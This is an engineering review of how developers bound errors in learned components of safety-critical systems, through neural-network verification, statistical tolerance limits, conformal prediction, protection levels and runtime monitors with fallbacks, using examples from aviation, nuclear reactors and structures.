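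Even here, a single radius can mislead. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives a region of radius 0.28 in which an ACAS Xu network always advises "clear of conflict". The network receives scaled inputs. If each input is scaled by its full operating range, a radius of 0.28 allows an error of about 17,000 feet in distance or 101 degrees in one angle, provided the other inputs are exact. A designer would rather have separate limits, such as 500 feet and 2 degrees, to compare with the errors on the sensors' data sheets. Verification tools can provide these limits because they accept a different range for each input.

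### Are the proofs too narrow and too expensive?

The National Academies committee judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It noted that researchers tested their tools on small images and that simple pixel changes often cannot describe real shifts such as weather. Durand and colleagues called formal verifiers slow and limited to small networks of simple design.

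Results from 2026 have made part of this out of date. The committee named VGG-16 as an example of a network too large for existing methods, but α,β-CROWN has now verified all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. The committee also recommended using generative models to learn realistic changes. Six tools have now solved all 72 questions in a benchmark of slanted handwritten digits that builds on the work the committee cited.

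The proofs for cameras are still narrow. The competition's hardest image benchmark uses networks that developers trained specifically to be easy to certify:

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Right answers | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 steps of 255 | 84 per cent | 66 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 57 per cent | 35 per cent |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 step of 255 | 41 per cent | 28 per cent |

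A network required to tolerate a change of eight brightness steps is wrong on more than four images in ten. That is too inaccurate for almost any safety function, and eight steps is a small change compared with the effect of dusk or fog. Ordinarily trained networks may have hardly any tolerance. The traffic-sign networks are up to 96 per cent accurate on German signs, yet the best tool found violations for 36 of 45 questions and proved none of the other nine.

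Computing time also remains a problem. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 questions about the specially trained networks, and those failures alone took up to 35 days of computing. The object-detection benchmark uses images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces most of the detector with a much smaller network. The benchmark with the largest input has 1.2 million input values, but the tools found violations of all six of its properties, so it provides no example of a proof at that scale.

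Each proof about images also covers only one image and small variations of it. Certifying a thousand photographs of runways doesn't certify the next one, so the developer still has to estimate from a sample what proportion of images can be certified. For networks with a few measured inputs, a proof can cover the whole operating range, so this limitation matters little for collision avoidance or engine monitoring but a good deal for a camera-based detector.

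### The proof and the program

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right and 1 when it subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that can vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was misled. An attacker would need to know the deployed hardware and software, and an honest developer's network contains no such trap. What remains for an honest developer is ordinary rounding, for which the Lipschitz radius can include an allowance. If the program's score gap always lies within η of the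 exact one, the radius becomes

R = (g(x) − 2η) / L

where g(x) is now the gap that the program itself computes. With a gap of 2.4 and an η of 0.0001, the radius shrinks by less than a hundredth of one per cent. But someone has to prove η for the actual hardware, and Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed program is much harder computationally than bounding the exact network. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as an alternative.

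A larger gap arises when developers convert the network for the target computer. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a property can be proved about one object while the deployed system executes another. A proof about the trained model does not carry over to a version with fewer connections or numbers stored with fewer bits, so the developer has to verify the converted version or bound the difference between the two versions' outputs. Checking the program's code directly would close the gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to do this with general software verifiers had mixed results.

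The verification tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such mistake. A false "verified" result can be hard to catch, because the organisers can refute it only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool reported all 200 transformer properties as verified, 77 more than the winner, on a benchmark whose designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

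The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Test results like these do not rule out errors on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require every "verified" answer to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

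## Margins on the output: error bounds that set a distance, a load limit or a power limit

A certified radius is how far an input may change without changing a model's answer. Many learned components return a number, such as a temperature, a position or a breaking load, and the designer also needs to know how far that number may be from the true value. With a bound on the error, the designer can leave a matching margin of distance, load or power.

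### Why 59 runs are enough

Nuclear engineers have set limits of this kind for decades. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel, called the cladding, heat up quickly. One criterion for this accident, given by Kloos and Pointner (2016) in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, is that the hottest cladding must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95 per cent, at a stated confidence level. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, the 95 per cent comes from a guide in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed it as sufficient for "high probability". The confidence level is usually also 95 per cent, so engineers call this a 95/95 tolerance limit.

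Engineers can't collect data by breaking pipes in real reactors, so they simulate pipe breaks. Because they know inputs such as the fuel's conductivity only roughly, they draw each one at random from its plausible range, run the simulation and repeat. Wilks's method, from the 1940s, uses the highest temperature from all the runs as the limit.

The number of runs follows from one line of probability. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of falling below the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs stay under. The highest of n runs is too low to serve as a limit only if every run falls below that percentile, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The confidence is therefore

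1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.9515 for 59. This is the calculation for failure-free testing again, with a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent. If the highest of 59 temperatures is 1,090 °C, the engineers have 110 degrees to spare.

The method works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution, but its limit is often higher than necessary. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The limit from 59 runs was 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, about 41 per cent too high. With 93 runs, engineers may use the second-highest result, which averages about 2.1.

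A tolerance limit has the same unit as the simulated quantity, in this case degrees. It assumes that the runs are independent, the input ranges are right and the simulation is accurate. A learned model that imitates the simulation can replace 59 slow runs with millions of fast ones, but the limit then applies to the model's output, not the simulation's. If the model's predictions are 60 degrees too low in the hottest cases, the limit will be too, and more runs won't fix it. Engineers can correct for this by comparing the model with the original simulation in those cases and adding a randomly drawn model error to each run. If the fuel design changes, they have to revise the input ranges and check the model again.

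### From scatter to a power limit

In a pressurised-water reactor, small bubbles on the cladding carry heat away efficiently. When the heat flow per unit of surface exceeds a limit called the critical heat flux, the bubbles crowd together and keep water off the metal, and the cladding temperature jumps. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling. The departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) is the critical heat flux predicted by a model, divided by the actual heat flux at the same spot. The model predicts the jump at a ratio of 1, but it has errors, so the lowest permitted ratio has to be above 1.

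Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft guide by NRC staff, describe how developers set that limit. They raise the power of a heated test bundle until the temperature jumps, then divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. A result below 1 means that the jump came earlier than predicted. If the results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

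l = μ − kσ and DNBR limit = 1/l + b

where k, from published tables, depends on the number of tests and gives 95/95 coverage. The allowance b often does no more than round the limit up.

The next table assumes a mean of 1 and a spot where the model predicts the jump at 1.5 megawatts per square metre.

| Scatter σ | Tests | k | DNBR limit | Permitted heat flux (MW/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 100 | 1.927 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
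| 0.08 | 1,000 | 1.727 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 1.727 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

Halving the scatter lets the operator draw about 8 per cent more heat from the same fuel, which gives reactor owners a reason to want better models. The limit covers only the heat-flux model, so designers have to allow for uncertain plant conditions as well.

This procedure does not require the model to have a physical explanation. The NRC staff already treat these models as data-driven, and remark that a developer could even guess the coefficients as long as the tests quantify the resulting error. A learned model can therefore go through the same procedure.

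The procedure assumes that all the test results come from one population. Suppose 900 tests have a mean ratio of 1.01 and 100 tests with an unusual power distribution have a mean of 0.91, both with a scatter of 0.06. Pooling them gives a limit of 1.14. A rod at that limit would suffer the temperature jump in about 4 per cent of cases overall, but in 29 per cent of cases with the unusual power distribution.

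The staff instead test the groups separately and take the limit from the worst one, which is 1.26 here. Splitting the data too many ways causes false alarms, since 14 tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level have an even chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Plots of the error against one variable at a time can also miss a bad region. A newer method that examines three variables together has found several such regions, which required more analysis or testing.

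A second weakness is how developers define the domain. They usually state a minimum and a maximum for each variable, which gives a box with many corners that no test has reached. One engineer described the region where the model is useful as a "hyper-jelly bean". If the reactor may enter a region with little test data, the developer can add a bias to the limit or show that the model errs on the safe side there.

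### Learned heat-flux models outside their training data

Most public measurements of critical heat flux come from single heated tubes, whereas reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water mixing between them. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models trained on about 24,000 tube measurements work for rod bundles. They ran the models inside the reactor simulation code CTF and compared the results with 4,863 tests on square rod bundles. Some of the models are hybrids, in which a neural network predicts a correction to a conventional formula or lookup table.

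| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Errors above 25 per cent, tubes | Errors above 25 per cent, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 11.9 % | 23.5 % | 22.0 % | 45.7 % |
| Table with learned correction | 6.9 % | 15.5 % | 11.9 % | 29.1 % |
| Same, with heated length as an extra input | 5.1 % | 21.8 % | 5.9 % | 43.2 % |
| Network alone, with heated length | 5.4 % | 18.3 % | 6.3 % | 32.0 % |

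The learned models in the table beat the lookup table on the bundles, but their errors were at least twice as large as on tubes, and the model with the lowest error on tubes lost most of its advantage. A developer who had chosen a model by its tube results would not have picked the most accurate one for bundles.

Furlong and colleagues also measured how far the bundle conditions lay outside the training data. About 67 per cent fell within the tube range of each variable separately, but only 49 per cent fell within the region that the tube data enclose when the variables are taken together, and 36 per cent when heated length was included. The typical bundle condition was 29 times as far from its nearest tube measurement as tube measurements were from each other. Much of the distance came from the diameter, which is the width of the pipe for a tube but a calculated value for the gap between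 rods for a bundle.

These errors would lead to a restrictive DNBR limit. If they were normally distributed and centred on zero, the shares above 25 per cent would imply a scatter of about 0.24 for the table with learned correction and 0.34 for the table alone, giving DNBR limits of roughly 1.7 and 2.3. Both limits are probably too high, because all the methods tended to underpredict the critical heat flux, which is the safe direction. Limits for approved bundle models usually lie between about 1.1 and 1.3.

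Part of the scatter comes from the simulation code CTF, which calculates the local flow that the models need to predict the heat flux. In one bundle, changing one turbulent-mixing coefficient moved the DNBR by more than 45 per cent. For this reason the NRC staff want developers to validate a heat-flux model and its simulation code together, and to repeat the validation when either changes.

In a smaller study, *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026), the DNBR from a corrected lookup table ran about 0.25 above the uncorrected one along a test bundle and came close to the location of the temperature jump. Designers could use a gain of that size if it held across all the relevant tests. The next step is to put a defensible bound on the errors in these predictions. Slides from OECD/NEA (2025), the nuclear agency of the OECD countries, list uncertainty quantification and fuel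 bundles as topics for the second phase of an international benchmark on learned heat-flux models.

### Conformal prediction

The formula for l needs a normal distribution. Conformal prediction works for any distribution and any model, and adds a bound to a finished model without retraining it. For the warehouse truck that estimates distances to obstacles, the most common version, split conformal prediction, would run as follows:

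1. Freeze the network and collect n new cases with known distances, which played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score, here the number of metres by which the network overestimated the distance.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted error rate α, take the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
5. In operation, subtract q from every estimated distance.

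With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 90. If the next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th calibration score. Engineers call this probability the coverage. If errors in both directions matter, they score the size of the error and use an interval of plus or minus q around the prediction.

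For an error rate of 10⁻³, the rank is (n + 1) × 0.999. With fewer than 999 cases, this exceeds n and the method gives no finite bound. With exactly 999, q is the largest error in the set, so one mislabelled case could determine the truck's braking distance. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, the team would need at least 999,999,999 cases.

Even 999 cases are too few for the actionable margin. The 10⁻³ is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn, and the rate for the set it did draw may be higher. If the team uses the largest of 999 errors as its bound, the chance that future errors exceed the bound at a rate above 10⁻³ is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. Having 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻³ takes 2,995 cases, close to the 3,000 that the 3/n rule gives.

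*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) compares the method with two popular ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, on a network that predicts how heat spreads through a chip. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among five separately trained networks | 52 % | 0.013 |
| Spread among 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off | 77 % | 0.021 |
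| Conformal prediction, one run of the network | 89 % | 0.019 |

The conformal intervals were narrower than those from the 50 runs and still covered more cases. Their coverage of just under 90 per cent is consistent with the guarantee, which allows coverage to fall slightly short for a single calibration set. Networks trained on the same data share mistakes, so the spread of their predictions is an unreliable error bound unless someone checks it against real errors.

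### Coverage in fog

Coverage is an average over all cases. If one approach in a thousand takes place in fog and the network fails in fog every time, coverage can still be 99.9 per cent. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a study of models for reactor physics, describes two ways to address this. Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration cases into groups and computes a separate q for each, so the guarantee holds within every group. Normalisation divides each error by an estimate of how difficult the case is, so harder cases get wider intervals.

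Calibrating the bound separately for each condition takes a lot of data. At an error rate of 10⁻³, each condition needs 999 cases, so 20 conditions need 19,980. Normalising the bound by estimated difficulty needs no extra groups, but it guarantees the error rate only on average across conditions, and it helps in fog only if the difficulty estimate rises there. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), an aviation thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes judging learned predictors by their exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a threshold. It sets a global requirement, a local one and an operational tolerance, so a good average would not be enough.

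Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. In the heat-flux results, for example, a ±25 per cent interval for the lookup table with learned correction would have covered 88 per cent of the tube measurements but only 71 per cent of the bundle tests.

If only the frequency of conditions has changed and engineers know the new frequencies, they can weight the calibration scores to match, as they would to correct a test set with too many snowy approaches. Weighting can't help with conditions missing from the calibration set. Engineers can also adjust the interval during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slowly otherwise. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target, but only if the true value becomes known soon after each prediction. The system must also be able to tolerate the misses,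 so the method suits forecasting electricity demand much better than landing an aircraft.

### Protection levels for a camera landing

Satellite navigation receivers compute a bound on their own position error during flight. This bound, called the protection level, is a distance that the error will exceed only with a very small stated probability, even if the receiver has failed to detect a faulty measurement. The alert limit is the largest error allowed for the manoeuvre. When the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew uses other instruments. For satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet, the vertical alert limit is 35 metres.

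*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a camera. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in an image and gives each an uncertainty in pixels. Because the real corners' positions are known, a solver can find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the image. The four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking.

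The solver's best fit leaves a mismatch, the residual, and the system rejects the image if the residual is too large. Some faults shift the estimated position a long way while adding little to the residual. For each corner, the algorithm finds the worst such fault and calculates

protection level = g · λ + k · σ

where g is the position error per unit of residual for that worst fault, λ is the largest fault that the check could still miss with the permitted probability, σ is the standard deviation of the position from ordinary noise, and k is the number of standard deviations that the risk budget requires. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 10⁻⁵ and split it equally between noise and faults. They assume that the network misplaces each corner with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The check may then miss at most 1.25 per cent of faults, which makes λ about 7 and k about 4.6.

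They simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with normally distributed errors of one pixel. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection levels were:

| Direction | Attitude estimated from the image | Attitude known from other instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Along the approach | more than 700 m | less than 140 m |
| Sideways | 24 to 52 m, for sideways and vertical | about 2.5 m |
| Vertical | see above | about 6 m |

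The distance along the approach is hard to estimate because a small change in pitch shifts the image in almost the same way as a change in distance. On a 3-degree glide path, a distance error of 700 metres corresponds to a height error of 37 metres. Using more points along the runway edges tightens the error bound on this distance. At 1 kilometre, the bound fell from more than 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20 and less than 26 metres with 30. The bound is proportional to the pixel noise, so a designer can work backwards from the alert limit to the accuracy the network needs.

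The fault rate of 10⁻⁴ is the weakest part of the calculation, because satellite operators have records of past faults, whereas there are none for networks that find runway corners. With four corners, the method can check for only one faulty corner at a time. If the corners fail independently with probability p, two or more fail together with a probability of about 6p². This is negligible at 10⁻⁴, but at 1.3 × 10⁻³ (one corner in 770), double faults alone use up the risk budget and no finite protection level exists.

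The network may also get all four corners wrong at once, for example by mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway. The four points can then fit a wrong position with almost no residual. Extra points on the same taxiway would not expose the mistake, but an independent position source could.

Distribution shift can also make σ too small. In haze, σ should rise, which enlarges the protection level and makes the system unavailable. If σ doesn't rise enough, the bound is too tight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which developed the underlying system, reports well-calibrated uncertainties below one pixel on runway images. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) finds that a normal distribution describes landing images comparatively well, and attributes this to their limited variety. These results are encouraging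 for typical errors, but k = 4.6 depends on errors that occur a few times in a million, which ordinary calibration tests hardly cover. Satellite engineers handle the same problem by replacing the measured distribution with a wider normal one that covers its tails. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure the fault rate and test the method on real runway images.

### Resistance factors for a learned strength model

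Structural engineers multiply a member's predicted strength by a resistance factor φ below 1 and the expected load by a load factor γ above 1, then require the reduced strength to be at least as large as the increased load. They choose φ based on a reliability index β, the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. An index of 3 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 740.

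Engineers can calibrate φ for a learned strength model as they do for a formula. They compare its predictions with laboratory tests and record the mean μ and the relative scatter of measured over predicted strength. They then combine that scatter with the variation in materials and dimensions to get V_R, the total relative variation in strength. If strength and load both follow lognormal distributions, and the expected load is the average one with a relative variation of V_Q, the factor is

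φ = μ · γ / exp(β · √(V_R² + V_Q²))

Take β = 3, γ = 1.4, μ = 1, a variation of 11 per cent from materials and dimensions, and 15 per cent in the load. A column with a predicted strength of 500 kilonewtons may then carry:

| Scatter of the strength model | Resistance factor | Permitted factored load |
|---|---|---|
| 15 % | 0.68 | 340 kN |
| 10 % | 0.74 | 370 kN |
| 5 % | 0.78 | 390 kN |
| 0 % | 0.80 | 400 kN |

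A more accurate model raises the permitted load, but with diminishing returns, because even a perfect model would not remove the variation in concrete, steel and loads.

A flexible model can fit its training tests to within 5 per cent but be off by 15 per cent on new ones. An engineer who calibrated φ on the training tests would use 0.78 instead of the correct 0.68, and the reliability index would fall from 3 to 2.4, or one failure in 130. Calibrating φ on laboratory tests kept out of the training prevents this.

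Size is a harder problem, because laboratories mostly test small members and builders also use large ones. Suppose a learned model overestimates the strength of deep beams, so that their measured strength averages 80 per cent of the prediction. A factor of 0.78 then gives them a reliability index of 1.8 and a failure probability of about 3 per cent. A separate factor of about 0.63 for deep beams restores the index to 3, but setting it requires tests on enough deep beams to measure the overestimate. Until those tests exist, the engineer has to restrict the model to the sizes in its test data or use the conventional formula for larger members.

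## Monitors and fallbacks that keep the system inside its margin

A safety margin holds only under stated conditions, which can change during a flight or drive. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the learned component or the vehicle during operation and triggers a fallback when a check fails.

### The Simplex design and ASTM F3269

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the aviation standard of that number, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a simple, thoroughly verified controller protects a complex one that performs better. Sha called this using "simplicity to control complexity". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex for systems too complex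 to verify in full.

The standards body ASTM International published the current edition of F3269 as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a function safe before flight. Slides from NASA describe its origin in the agency's work on small drones, which used monitors to prevent collisions with the ground, keep a drone inside a geofence and force a landing. The design has four parts besides the learned component:

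- The input manager checks sensor data before the other parts use them.
- The safety monitor compares the state of the aircraft, or the output of the learned component, with a trigger threshold.
- The switch connects either the learned component or the fallback to the controls.
- The recovery function, which is the fallback, keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

A geofence monitor needs only the drone's position and speed, so it works however the network chooses its route.

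According to Nagarajan and colleagues, all four parts need the assurance level that the learned component's function would otherwise require. If that is level A, the monitor and fallback must also reach level A, which is feasible for a few hundred lines of conventional code. The aircraft may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. Designers must close any gap in this coverage or forbid flight in those conditions.

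### How early the fallback has to start

The ASTM standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the 2017 edition, the designer sets the distance between them by adding up the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to decide, and the time for the fallback to begin and complete its manoeuvre. The designer may then add a safety buffer.

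For a drone flying towards a geofence, the distance from the fence at which the fallback must start is

D = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) + e + s

where v is the speed, t the total delay before braking begins, a the hardest acceleration that the learned component could command during the delay, b the braking that the fallback can guarantee, e the position error and s the buffer. The term with a matters because the component may be misbehaving until the switch disconnects it.

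With invented but plausible values of 4 metres per second squared for a, 3 metres for e and 10 metres for s, the threshold is:

| Speed | Delay | Guaranteed braking | Distance from the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 84 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 37 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 132 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 145 m |

On a field 300 metres wide, the 84-metre threshold leaves a strip of 132 metres in which the learned component may fly the aircraft. Halving the speed widens the strip to 227 metres. ASTM allows a threshold that changes in flight, so the monitor can recalculate D as the speed changes.

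*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cites Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars, as an example of a monitor. These rules calculate the following distance with almost the same sum, but subtract the distance the car ahead would need to stop if it braked as hard as possible.

Designers also have to decide when the learned component may take over again. If it does so as soon as the drone recrosses the threshold, the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Using a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned component than for taking it away prevents this.

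### What a monitor does to the failure rate

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses 1 per cent of these failures. If the misses are independent of the kind of failure and the fallback always works, the system fails with a probability of 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

Some causes disable both at once. Glare can hide a pedestrian from the detector and also make the monitor's camera useless. If a share c of the component's failures also blinds the monitor, then

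P(failure) = p · [c + (1 − c) · m]

where p is the component's failure probability and m the monitor's miss rate for the other failures. With c = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 and the system fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per demand, eleven times as often as under independence.

| Share of failures that blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 % of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1 % of the rest |
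|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 % | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 % | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 % | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Once a monitor and the component it checks share a tenth of their failures, making the monitor ten times as sensitive barely helps, so the money is better spent on a different kind of sensor.

Even a simple monitor can need a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent of failures, a team must see it catch 299 failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that takes about 299,000 demands, almost as many as the 300,000 needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand for the whole system directly. Testing the monitor separately saves work only if the team can artificially provoke failures that resemble real ones, or can prove the monitor correct by conventional means.

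Changing the learned component can also make its monitor less effective. One of the main attractions of the design is that engineers can update the learned component without repeating the safety argument, but *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems loses this advantage. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. Improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and a round of training could make the car less safe overall even when it made the controller safer.

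Under the formula, if training halves p to 5 × 10⁻⁴ but the remaining failures are the difficult ones, so that c rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the system's failure probability increases from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. A team that replaces the network therefore has to measure c again.

### What monitors can check, and how well they do it

Operating-domain monitors check whether conditions match those the designers declared, for example by comparing an aircraft's position with the permitted approach path. Out-of-distribution detectors check whether an image resembles the training data. Other monitors check the model itself, using its confidence, the width of its conformal interval or the values inside the network. Confidence scores need care because, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes, a model can be wrong with high confidence.

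*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one monitor of each of these kinds on a network that finds the runway in simulated landing images. The domain monitor checked position and attitude. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model monitor recorded the ranges of the network's last internal values for correct detections in training, and rejected images whose values fell outside them.

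The test had 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. It got 20.2 per cent of them wrong by a strict criterion, under which a detected outline must closely match the real runway. The published shares of all images convert into these rates:

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 % | 0 % | 20.2 % |
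| Operating domain | 23 % | 20 % | 19.6 % |
| Unfamiliar input | 20 % | 19 % | 19.9 % |
| Model's internal values | 20 % | 8 % | 18.1 % |
| All three | 48 % | 39 % | 17.7 % |

In Dario and colleagues' test, the three monitors together caught about half the errors but reduced the error rate in the accepted images by only 2.5 percentage points. The paper emphasises that the monitors complement each other, but only the one that checked the network's internal values was clearly selective. The domain and unfamiliar-input monitors did hardly better on this test than discarding images at random, which would catch a fifth of the errors by discarding a fifth of the images. Dario and colleagues call the availability with all three monitors insufficient for safety-critical use.

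They then degraded the images with blur, noise, fog and brightness, which changed the rates considerably. In medium fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught 76 per cent of the errors but also rejected 79 per cent of the correct answers. Under the heaviest noise it rejected every image, which is sensible when the network is wrong on 82 per cent of them. The internal-values monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors in that noise. It takes its data from the network it checks, so a disturbance that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too. The miss rates of 24 per cent in fog and 94 per cent in noise are far higher than the 1 per cent used in the arithmetic above.

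### Physical limits and control barrier functions

A fourth kind of monitor ignores the model and checks a physical safety limit, such as the distance to a fence or an obstacle. Control barrier functions turn this check into a continuous filter. The designer chooses a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit, and permits only commands for which

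dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. Near the limit, h may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

For example, if the warehouse truck must stay at least 1 metre from any obstacle, then h = d − 1, where d is its distance from the obstacle. When the truck drives straight at the obstacle, h falls at the truck's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α · (d − 1). With α = 0.5 per second, the truck may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres away and at 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away, and it must stand still at 1 metre. The learned planner can command any speed up to this limit. The guarantee requires a correct value of d and brakes that can slow the truck at 1 metre per second squared. If d comes from a network with an error bound of 0.4 metres, the limit becomes 0.5 · (d − 1.4).

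Dario and colleagues did not test such a monitor. Its error rates depend mostly on its sensor, so a designer can calculate them. Suppose a truck normally passes shelves with 30 centimetres of room, and its lidar errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the monitor acts on any reading below 20 centimetres, it misses a truck touching a shelf in about 3 readings per 100,000 and raises a false alarm in 2.3 per cent of readings on a normal pass. With a threshold of 15 centimetres, both rates are 0.13 per cent.

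### The Safety Net for collision avoidance

A monitor could be perfect if its designers knew in advance every mistake the learned component would make. Collision avoidance comes close to this, because a table holds the right answer for each state on a grid.

The compressed ACAS Xu networks clearly need correction. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the lookup tables they compress. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states that need no action, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need a turn.

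Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed storing the cases a neural network gets wrong. In the newer version by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the developer trains a network on the whole lookup table, runs it on every grid point, and saves each point where its advice is wrong, along with the correct advice. In flight, a check module searches this list first and uses the network only if the state is not there. Overfitting does no harm here because the network never has to generalise beyond the grid.

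| System | Grid points | Network agrees with the table | Network | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 2.2 million | 99.65 % | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 36.5 million | 97.77 % | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that the full system's table needs, and with the 512 MB of memory in some flight computers. Both versions answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop machine. On the grid, the combined system always gives the right answer, and a poor network only makes the list of corrections longer.

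The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between them, the program rounds the state to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The test systems are also much smaller than the real ones, and the horizontal case fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

This makes the comparison with 4 GiB too generous. An array with one byte of advice for each grid point would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. That is less than either Safety Net, and there would be no network to certify. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full-scale horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each part. At that scale, an array with one byte per state would no longer fit in the flight computer, so compression would be useful. Whether a Safety Net would fit is untested.

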